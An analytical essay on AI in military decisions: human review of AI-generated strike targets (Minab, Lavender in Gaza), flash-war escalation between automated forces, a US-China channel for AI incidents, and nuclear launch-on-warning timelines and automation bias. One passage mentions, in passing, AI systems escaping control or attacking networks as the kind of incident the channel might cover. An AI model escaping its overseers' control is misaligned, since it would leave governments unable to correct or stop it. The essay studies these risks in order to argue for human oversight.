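*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing on 16 September, a few days before the officials' account appeared. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. That point holds at any speed, but the headline also makes a claim about speed, which the arithmetic above supports only where the military has too few reviewers or a target is about to move.

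The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from CENTCOM or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to reveal how long anyone had spent on the Minab file.

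A useful reviewer needs the right skills. The Pentagon had specialists in civilian harm who mapped where civilians live and work around a site, assessed whether any were present, and developed less risky ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of their units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that headcount across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, and that CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. If each review takes one person two hours, ten people working 12-hour days could review 60 targets a day and finish 1,000 in 17 days. One person would need more than five months. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of the planning. They couldn't say whether the team's review would have raised questions about the site.

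Even a skilled reviewer can do little to catch errors without independent evidence. Suppose ten files in a list of 1,000 are badly out of date. A reviewer who sees only the files may catch none of the ten, even with an hour for each, because the files look consistent. With fresh images, she might catch eight. Stanley told a conference in May that people and machines should each check the other for mistakes, according to Breaking Defense. That works only when the person has information that the machine's recommendation doesn't depend on.

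A bill that three House members introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The idea is sensible, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. At Minab, a planner who checked Maven's recommendation against the Defense Intelligence Agency's database would have found the same mistake in both.

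Software could supply some of the missing evidence. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some inconsistencies. If such a function had been able to search the system where the analyst left her note in 2019, it might have found the school in seconds, but it would still miss a change that nobody had recorded.

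Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report from July in which three sources said that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence went unheeded before the strike. If this account is right, some people spotted the general problem in time but couldn't make anyone act on it, and adding more of them wouldn't have helped. A reviewer has the authority to refuse if a target comes off the list when she objects and stays off until somebody resolves the objection.

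Finally, some approvals can't be divided among a larger team, because their purpose is to have one person weigh them together. Thirty reviewers might each, with good reason, approve the destruction of one bridge and together cut a city off from its food. Only someone who sees all thirty approvals would notice. Other approvals belong to a commander or minister because of the political risk. If 5 per cent of 1,000 targets need the commander's approval, she has 50 to review, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each. Adding reviewers wouldn't shorten that time, but she could ask for fewer such targets per day or start on them earlier.

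### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known report of people approving machine-made targets too quickly comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The sources also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

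The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The two sides disagree about what the software does as well as how long people spend checking its output. Neither the military's rule nor the recollections of six officers can establish how often analysts actually examined targets independently.

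If the officers are right, the number of targets doesn't explain the 20 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 targets on the list would take about 6,200 hours, or less than a month for 20 people working 12-hour days. The enemy doesn't seem to have set the deadline either. According to the same report, the army often struck people at home at night. The moment when a man arrives home may be fleeting, but analysts can examine days earlier whether he is a militant.

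The officers in Gaza described a check that was too short to test the machine's answer. Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the review at Minab, but the main fault there seems to have been that the reviewers lacked the right information or didn't use it. A minimum review time would address the problem in Gaza but might not help with the one at Minab.

### Who set the pace

In the war with Iran, the enemy's actions set some of the deadlines. Iranian launchers could move and fire. Stanley says that in the early days Iran aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. If a launcher was left until the next morning, people could have died overnight. No reorganisation of the staff would have given a reviewer much more time on such targets.

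The pace of the first day is harder to assign. Officials told Bloomberg that planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That is a sound military reason to hit many targets at once, because crews scatter and ships leave port after the first explosion. It doesn't explain why the reviews had to be rushed, since the United States chose the date. The officials traced the compressed schedule to the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault. President Trump could have started a week later or with 700 targets. (Delay might have had its own costs, for example if Iran had noticed the preparations and dispersed its forces early.)

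The Minab building had stood behind its own wall for about nine years and wasn't going to disperse. Taking it off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a recent photograph would have removed one target out of more than 1,000. The staff in CENTCOM's headquarters faced a real deadline, but people in Washington had set it and could have moved it.

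## Check whether local fighting can escalate before headquarters acts

Two automated forces that start shooting at each other could create a deadline that no headquarters chose, unlike the one Washington set for the first day's strikes on Iran. Suppose the commander with the depots has until tonight to decide whether to strike across the border. If drones on both sides start a battle at ten in the morning, the neighbour may be in the war by noon, and she would no longer have that choice to make.

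People who fear a flash war have in mind something like local fighting that escalates before headquarters acts. If they are right, fast fighting can shorten the time a commander has to decide, even when she has only one decision to make.

### How a flash war would start

Nobody has recorded a flash war, so the case for expecting one rests on reasoning and on comparisons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe political crisis in which two countries have placed swarms of armed drones close together. With the last steps filled in, the sequence goes like this:

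1. Commanders on both sides write the drones' rules in advance, because the drones would have to react within a fraction of a second.
2. One side's software detects what looks like an attack. It may be a real attack, a malfunction, or sunlight that the software mistakes for a rocket flame.
3. The drones fire, since drones that wait may be destroyed first.
4. The other side's software detects real shots and fires back.
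5. Each reply triggers another, and both sides lose drones and perhaps nearby ships or radars.
6. Political leaders hear about the fighting when people are already dead, and it is too late for both sides to pull back quietly.

Each side can test its own software thoroughly, but not against the enemy's. Altmann and Sauer therefore think nobody could predict how two swarms would interact.

Whether the fighting grows depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose both sides' software fires three missiles for every two it detects, and one side fires 16 by mistake. The replies are then 24, 36, 54 and 81 missiles, so each side's salvo is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its previous one. If each reply takes ten seconds, all four take 40 seconds. If the software instead fires one missile for every two it detects, the replies are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the fighting dies out just as quickly. The people who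 write the software's rules therefore have a lot of influence over whether it spreads a clash or ends it.

Altmann and Sauer also describe a slow spiral from 2011, when two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. This took weeks, so one of the sellers had time to step in, but nobody would have had time if it had happened at machine speed.

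### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre compares a flash war to a flash crash, a sudden fall in prices that trading programs speed up. The best-known flash crash hit the US stock market on 6 May 2010.

At 2.32 that afternoon, an investment fund's program started selling about $4 billion of E-Minis, futures contracts whose price follows an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. For the next minute and a half, they mostly traded contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

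At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders place the buy orders that the market needed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2.51.

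People often exaggerate the speed of the fall in share prices on 6 May 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts it at over 9 per cent in five minutes. Two US regulators investigated the crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists their findings. Their final report, from that September, says the main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent from the previous day, then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. The 9 per cent is therefore roughly the total fall since the previous day's close, of which a little over half was sudden.

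The five-second pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a cent. Most prices had recovered by about three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Scharre worries that war has no equivalent of a trading halt. A financial exchange can stop all trading at once because every trader has accepted its rules. Two countries at war have no authority above them that can halt the fighting, a difference Altmann and Sauer also stress.

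The *Preventing a flash war* article concedes this, but proposes a treaty under which all military AI systems would contain a circuit breaker. If the numbers of fighters, fronts or types of weapon rose too fast, the software on both sides would suspend or reduce attacks. Each government would have to trust that the enemy's drones would stop. In discussing a ban on autonomous weapons, Altmann and Sauer point out that a country could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. A shared circuit breaker has the same weakness, and a government that cheated could destroy an enemy whose weapons had just paused.

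### What limits a war and not a market

According to the regulators, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. They could trade the same contracts repeatedly, whereas a missile can be fired only once. If each side in the drone example has 100 missiles, both run out within 50 seconds, and the fighting stops without outside intervention.

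Distance also slows a war down, whereas traders anywhere in the world can join a market crash at once. A warship travelling at 30 knots needs nine hours to cover 500 kilometres, so a fleet that far away can't join in at machine speed except with long-range missiles. A local battle can therefore spread quickly only among forces already within reach of each other.

A flash war would probably end sooner than a market crash, but even a short one could do permanent harm. A market that recovers in half an hour leaves some people poorer, though the exchanges could cancel trades. A battle that ends by itself after 50 seconds may leave ships sunk, hundreds of sailors dead and a coast undefended.

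The article on circuit breakers gives two examples in which, it says, commanders would have "only minutes to respond" and might rely entirely on AI. In one, Russian tanks cross the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. The gap is about 65 kilometres wide. Even unopposed, tanks averaging 20 kilometres an hour would need more than three hours to cross it, which is enough time for a commander to read a recommendation.

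In the other example, Chinese paratroopers fly towards Taiwan. At 500 kilometres an hour, a transport aircraft crosses 180 kilometres of sea in about 22 minutes, so air-defence crews would have little time. But an airborne invasion takes days to prepare, and satellites would probably see some of the preparation. Taiwan's government could use those days to decide what its air defences should do if the aircraft came.

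### Whether weapons or decisions set the pace

Someone sceptical of flash wars can use Amdahl's law to turn these limits into a general test, because it implies that automating decisions speeds up a fight a lot only if they take up most of its time. If two warships 500 kilometres apart fire cruise missiles at each other, each missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If each captain takes five minutes to decide on a reply, automating that decision cuts each exchange from 35 minutes to 30. But if two drones are so close that a shot arrives in five seconds, and a human operator takes a minute to decide, automating the decision cuts each exchange from 65 seconds to five.

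By this test, flash wars are most likely at short range, in cyberspace, and with weapons such as lasers that hit almost instantly. Propaganda campaigns might qualify too. A duel between distant ships wouldn't, and neither would most nuclear attacks, since missiles take time to arrive.

People who worry about flash wars can accept all this and still argue that a flash war may cause a slower, larger one. Suppose a country's defensive software answers a hacking attempt by attacking the computers it came from, and the other side's software responds in kind. Within seconds, one of these attacks reaches a computer that also carries warnings of nuclear attack. Neither government intended that, but the victim sees its warning system failing and suspects that the enemy is about to launch missiles.

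Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also notes that where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a purely conventional war could put the nuclear forces at risk.

I think the reply is right, but it changes what the speed argument can claim. The cyber exchange gives the government a frightening problem but doesn't show how soon it must act. If officials have two days to find out why the warning system failed, they can use them. They have little time only if they could lose something by waiting, such as the weapons they would need to respond.

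### Attacking early for fear of losing quickly

Fast weapons can also affect a government's decision before anyone has fired. Altmann and Sauer argue that three features of swarms together would make a surprise attack more tempting: drones keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, they can be cheap, and a defender would struggle to stop so many at once. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to strike first.

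Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government puts the cost of a war that it starts at 40, and the cost of a war in which the enemy strikes first at 100. If it waits, the enemy attacks with probability p, so waiting has an expected cost of 100p. Striking first looks better once

100p > 40

or, in other words, once the government thinks an attack is more than 40 per cent likely. If faster weapons raise the cost of being second to 200, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. In a crisis that gets steadily worse, the government reaches 20 per cent sooner than 40, so it decides to attack earlier.

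This can happen before anyone has launched a weapon, and it puts pressure on the strategic decision itself. But the government may have more than minutes to decide, because a crisis may take weeks to push the estimate from 10 per cent to 20. The government can also reduce what it would lose by being second, for example by dispersing its aircraft and ships. If that cuts the loss from 200 to 50, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

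Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made a related argument in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. As NTI's *Risky Business* summarises it, fighting at machine speed may help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster, and fear of losing quickly could lead nuclear-armed states to automate a first strike. Even a mistaken fear could have this effect, because governments act on what they believe about the enemy's speed.

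In his 2026 article, Horowitz still takes this danger seriously but raises several objections. Countries already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work reliably. He adds that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

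He expects the outcome to depend mainly on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability, its ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after an attack. A state that fears losing its weapons at the start has more reason to take risks with AI than a confident one. This fits the arithmetic above, since a state risks less by waiting if its forces can survive an attack. The same fast drones could therefore put heavy pressure on one government and very little on another.

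### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 offers a partial test of how quickly governments must respond to a fast mistake. On 3 July, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The ship's crew mistook the jet for an F-14 fighter and radioed warnings, but got no reply. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the jet.

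The captain of the *Vincennes* authorised the shots; the ship's Aegis system wasn't firing automatically. Some of his crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing. Scharre argues that people can handle vague guidance such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war" better than machines might, yet the people in charge of the *Vincennes* misjudged the aircraft even though they had accurate data.

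The two governments moved far more slowly than the ship had:

- On 3 July, President Reagan expressed regret but defended the shooting as a proper defensive action.
- On 11 July, he announced that the United States would offer compensation to the victims' families.
- On 14 July, the UN Security Council began to debate Iran's complaint.
- On 20 July, the Council passed a resolution expressing deep distress.
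- On 19 August, the Pentagon published its investigation.

Iranian leaders threatened revenge, but Iran didn't immediately attack the American fleet. On 18 July it announced that it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Historians disagree about how much the shooting influenced that decision.

These dates show only how much time the governments used. Still, neither seems to have lost an important option by taking days to respond, so they probably had at least that long. Earlier that year, an Iranian mine badly damaged the US frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* on 14 April, and the United States attacked Iranian ships and oil platforms on 18 April, so even a government that chose to retaliate had four days to prepare.

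Both cases come from a conflict between a superpower and a country exhausted by eight years of war, so they are weak evidence about a clash between equals. The delay in 1988 also depended partly on the absence of a chain of automatic return fire. The *Vincennes* fired at an aircraft that couldn't fire back. If Iranian missile batteries on the coast had automatically responded to its launch, and other American ships had responded to them, many more people might have died before anyone in Tehran or Washington knew about the airliner.

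### When the link holds

The comparison with the market and the case of the *Vincennes* suggest four conditions. Fast local fighting takes time away from higher command only when all of them hold:

1. The opposing forces can already reach each other, so weapons don't need long to arrive.
2. Each side's reply tends to provoke a larger one, and both have enough ammunition to continue.
3. Nobody can stop the exchange before it does serious damage.
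4. The damage, or the fear of more, gives higher command an earlier deadline.

Claims about flash war most often leave out the fourth condition. Suppose two swarms destroy each other over an uninhabited island in 50 seconds. The first three conditions hold, but if neither side can land troops there for a week, both governments may have days to decide what to do. Now suppose the swarms also destroy the radars that protect a capital, and enemy bombers are an hour away. Because of the fighting over the island, the government then has less than an hour to decide how to protect the city.

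Altmann and Sauer add that the escalation they describe requires both sides to have autonomous weapons. If only one side has them, its swarm may do terrible damage, but the enemy has no swarm to respond at the same speed.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. A writer who uses flash war to argue for faster command should therefore give a scenario that specifies the forces, distances and deadlines.

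### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In the days after a clash, a way for each government to tell the other that the first shot was a mistake would help. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls them "AI-related incidents". The White House statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Neither announcement defines what counts as an incident.

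The US and China were still setting up the channel in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was meant to let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as proposed. The two sides planned their next round of talks for 27 November, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

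The channel might not cover a clash between drones. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, not between their armed forces. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's own models, which sounds more like an AI system escaping control or attacking a network than a drone clash. To handle such incidents, the governments would also need information from AI companies. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the companies don't currently provide it, and that no US federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents.

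Even a working channel couldn't interrupt a 50-second exchange, because an official would need longer than that to find out what had happened. It could help afterwards, while both governments were deciding whether the attack was deliberate. Horowitz proposes an agreement that is closer to the military problem. It would cover incidents with autonomous systems and be modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy, ideally in peacetime, because it is hard to convince an enemy during a crisis that a software failure was an accident.

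Bessent also said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The agreement's scope is also unclear, because Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes but also spoke more narrowly of "major military actions". If only major actions count, the agreement might not apply to a patrol drone that fires at another drone, which is how a flash war would probably begin.

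The US and Chinese militaries also hold their own talks. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports a crisis-communication meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and a maritime safety meeting in Shanghai later that month. These talks are closer to the forces that might clash, but they depend on the political relationship between the two countries. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024.

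## Check for strategic deadlines of minutes in nuclear warning

Military talks that can lapse for twenty months are little use to a government whose satellites indicate that missiles are on the way. That government must make a strategic decision within minutes, whether the attack comes without warning or after weeks of conventional fighting. This is the best evidence for the claim that leaders sometimes have to decide almost as fast as gunners.

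The decision is whether to *launch on warning*, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads can destroy them in their silos. In the United States only the president can order it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) notes that the president doesn't have to consult anyone first.

### Seven minutes to deliberate

Bruce Blair, a former member of a US nuclear missile launch crew, estimated the timeline, in minutes, of a possible Russian attack with land-based missiles. The table follows his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

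| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
| 1 to 4 | Warning teams assess the data and report how confident they are |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command describes the attack and the possible responses |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars detect the missiles |
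| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews check the order, set the targets and send the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | The silo missiles leave |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The silo missiles need about ten minutes to get away once the president has decided, and the first warheads may land at minute 27. By the formula for the time available,

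27 − 10 = 17

so the president has to decide within 17 minutes of the Russian launch. Detection, assessment and briefing use up the first ten, which leaves seven.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the time for weighing options at "at best 2-3 minutes". Both figures are estimates of a process no president has gone through, and a lot would depend on how quickly officers reached the president. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that officers would consult more and more senior people before calling the president in an unclear case, but would probably call at once in a massive surprise attack.

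Planners prepare nuclear strikes in advance, since seven minutes would be far too short. They choose targets and weapons, lawyers check the plans, and a military aide carries the options in a briefcase wherever the president goes. According to Knight-Boyle, officials simplified the list of options after President Carter complained that it was too complicated for a quick decision. But nobody can know in advance whether a particular alarm is real. The radars that could confirm it do not detect the missiles until about ten minutes after launch, so the best evidence arrives while the president is already deliberating.

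### A missile from a nearby submarine

A submarine can fire from much closer than Russia. For a missile that climbs at 45 degrees, a rough flight time is

t = √(2R ÷ g)

where R is the distance in metres and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores the air, the curve of the earth and the time the engines burn. From 2,000 kilometres away, it gives 639 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes. The earth's curvature adds about one more, so call it 12.

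If such missiles were aimed at the silos, Blair's ten minutes for carrying out the order would leave

12 − 10 = 2

minutes from launch to decide. But the warning teams don't report until minute four. On these timings the president can't launch on warning at all, and no adviser, human or machine, could be fast enough to change that.

A more optimistic report from 1975 said that US missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). That would move the deadline to minute five, one minute after the warning teams' first report and quite possibly before anyone had reached the president. The same collection includes a 1968 history of the US bomber and missile command, which suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarines. With so little time,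 firing on warning would work only if somebody had authorised the launch beforehand.

Cruise missiles from a submarine could be worse still. Blair thinks that stealthy ones fired from just off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected, which would make launch on warning impossible.

### Flight time and policy

Physics sets a missile's flight time, but that time is a deadline only for a government that wants to fire its silo missiles before they are destroyed. In 1959, long before modern AI, White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to do this. The National Security Archive reports that the first warning radars, in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' notice. Satellites now detect the launch itself, which roughly doubles the notice of an attack from Russia.

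Officials have also doubted the policy for decades. A critique from the Carter administration said that the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

The main alternative is to ride out the attack and respond afterwards with weapons that survive. Submarines on patrol make this possible because an enemy can't find them all. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at minute 35 at the earliest, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. A president could therefore wait until the next day and still have submarines to command, provided somebody with the authority to give the order survives and can reach them. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this purpose, and a law sets out who succeeds a dead president.

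Some invented numbers show how much the submarines matter. Suppose launching on a false alarm costs 100, and waiting through a real attack costs 5, because the country loses its silo missiles but can still retaliate from the sea. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, launching is better only when

5p > 100(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 95 per cent. If the submarines were vulnerable too, so that waiting might cost 100, p would need to be above only 50 per cent. Survivable submarines thus give the president a good reason to wait unless the evidence is nearly conclusive.

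Congress ordered a study of this time pressure. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) found that most nuclear decisions would be less hurried. If an enemy used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, the United States might want to respond within hours or a few days to deter another strike. A president might have to decide within minutes or hours whether to destroy an enemy's weapons before they were used, but often nobody would know the deadline. A president would have only "a limited number of minutes" to launch the silo missiles before they were destroyed, and would feel strong pressure to do so only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. Chambers and colleagues consider this the least likely case.

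They still recommend keeping the option, because an attacker who can't be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack. That is a serious argument, but it justifies having the option more than using it. They also warn that a president who expects to die, or to lose contact with the forces, may feel pressure to order a strike early even if the submarines are safe. Better-protected communications would relieve that pressure more directly than a faster decision.

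### Petrov's five missiles

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer in a bunker outside Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket flames.

Scharre described Petrov's reasoning to 80,000 Hours. Petrov knew the satellite system was new, and he distrusted new technology of this kind. He thought it made no sense for the United States to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the chances that the warning was real were about even, but he felt that something was wrong. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

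Scharre says only that Petrov had little time. In later interviews, Petrov recalled deciding within about five minutes. If so, the radar check was weaker evidence than it sounds, because missiles from America would probably still have been below the horizon. His doubts about the system and about the size of the attack must have influenced his decision a good deal.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and his report spared them from deciding within minutes whether to respond to an attack. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but his superiors would still have had some minutes left, and the radars would have continued to detect nothing.

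American false alarms ended in a similar way. In 1979 somebody loaded a simulated Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made it display another false attack. Chambers and colleagues report that officials recognised every past false alarm before a president had to decide. This is only partly reassuring, because none of the alarms came during a war between nuclear powers.

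Petrov's doubts were also good statistics. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000 and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. If the chance of an attack tonight is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is about

(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

or 1 per cent. Suppose a radar that is equally reliable, and fails only for unrelated reasons, then reports the same attack. Both would raise a false alarm together on only one night in 100 million, so the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99 per cent. This is why the US military looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics.

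In a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack is one in a hundred before any alarm, the satellite's alarm alone is 99 per cent likely to be real. But a government has to estimate how severe the crisis is, and if it overestimates, it will trust a single faulty sensor.

### What AI could add to a warning system

The first argument for AI in warning systems is that it would save time. In Blair's timeline, people take three minutes to assess the satellite data. If AI did this instantly and the later steps moved up, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven. That would be a real improvement, but AI couldn't save much more time, because it can't make the missiles rise above the radar's horizon sooner, and a large part of the delay comes from getting the president and advisers on the line. Chambers and colleagues similarly conclude that even perfect detection would add only seconds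 or minutes.

AI might also make the warnings more accurate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce the risk of accidents and buy time. They were more worried about uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, which could cause accidents and miscalculation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that AI could make a warning system less likely to miss a real attack. People also make mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

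The main objection is that nobody has data on real nuclear attacks. Developers would have to train the software on simulations and couldn't test it in a real attack. Scharre's example of what can go wrong is VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict a surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in American blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents sent in worthless information, which was then used to make the predictions.

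A warning system that is nearly always right can also encourage automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a set of instruments. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with none. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants weren't nuclear watch officers, whose training might protect them. But an officer who has seen a system be right for ten years has more reason to believe it than Petrov had.

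Horowitz expects the danger to change with time. Early enthusiasm may lead officers to trust AI too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little and ignore a good system when it correctly identifies a false alarm. More experience should bring their trust closer to how reliable the system is. That seems plausible for software that people use every day, but watch officers may never see a real attack, so they may learn only how well the system recognizes false alarms.

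AI could also weaken the check that two separate sensors provide. If one program combines the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, a flaw in its training could make it misread both. Scharre suggests giving AI the narrower task of making the best case that an alarm is false, for example because somebody may have loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket. People could then check those possibilities. If the software were wrong, it would waste some of the minutes the president has to decide, but it wouldn't supply a reason to launch.

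Some governments have considered automating retaliation as well. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to Horowitz, most accounts describe a system that would look for signs of a nuclear attack, try to contact the General Staff, and pass launch authority to local commanders if nobody answered. A leader who trusted such a system could wait before ordering a launch, since killing the leader wouldn't prevent retaliation. But if the system mistook an earthquake and a broken telephone line for a nuclear attack, only the local commanders would be left to object.

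For now, the Pentagon doesn't seem to be rushing to use AI in nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Scharre and his colleague Michael Depp say that this use is "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

### Promises of human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". It made a similar commitment that year in a joint document with Britain and France. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" on 16 November 2024.

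The Biden–Xi statement is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties, and Biden has left office. Specialists still treat it as a foundation. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step, and American and Chinese experts proposed additions to it in September 2026, as described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government has endorsed the additions. Bessent's account of the later agreement between Trump and Xi doesn't mention nuclear weapons specifically.

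Russia wasn't part of the 2024 statement. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, says the three countries discussed an agreement around the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, but it gives no agreed text. It also says no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. The nuclear powers reportedly found the resolution's language too vague.

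Such a promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count silos, but Scharre points out that the evidence lies in software and procedures that no country will show a rival. He thinks the promise can still be worth making. If a government considers automated launch unwise, the possibility that a rival has adopted it is no reason to do the same.

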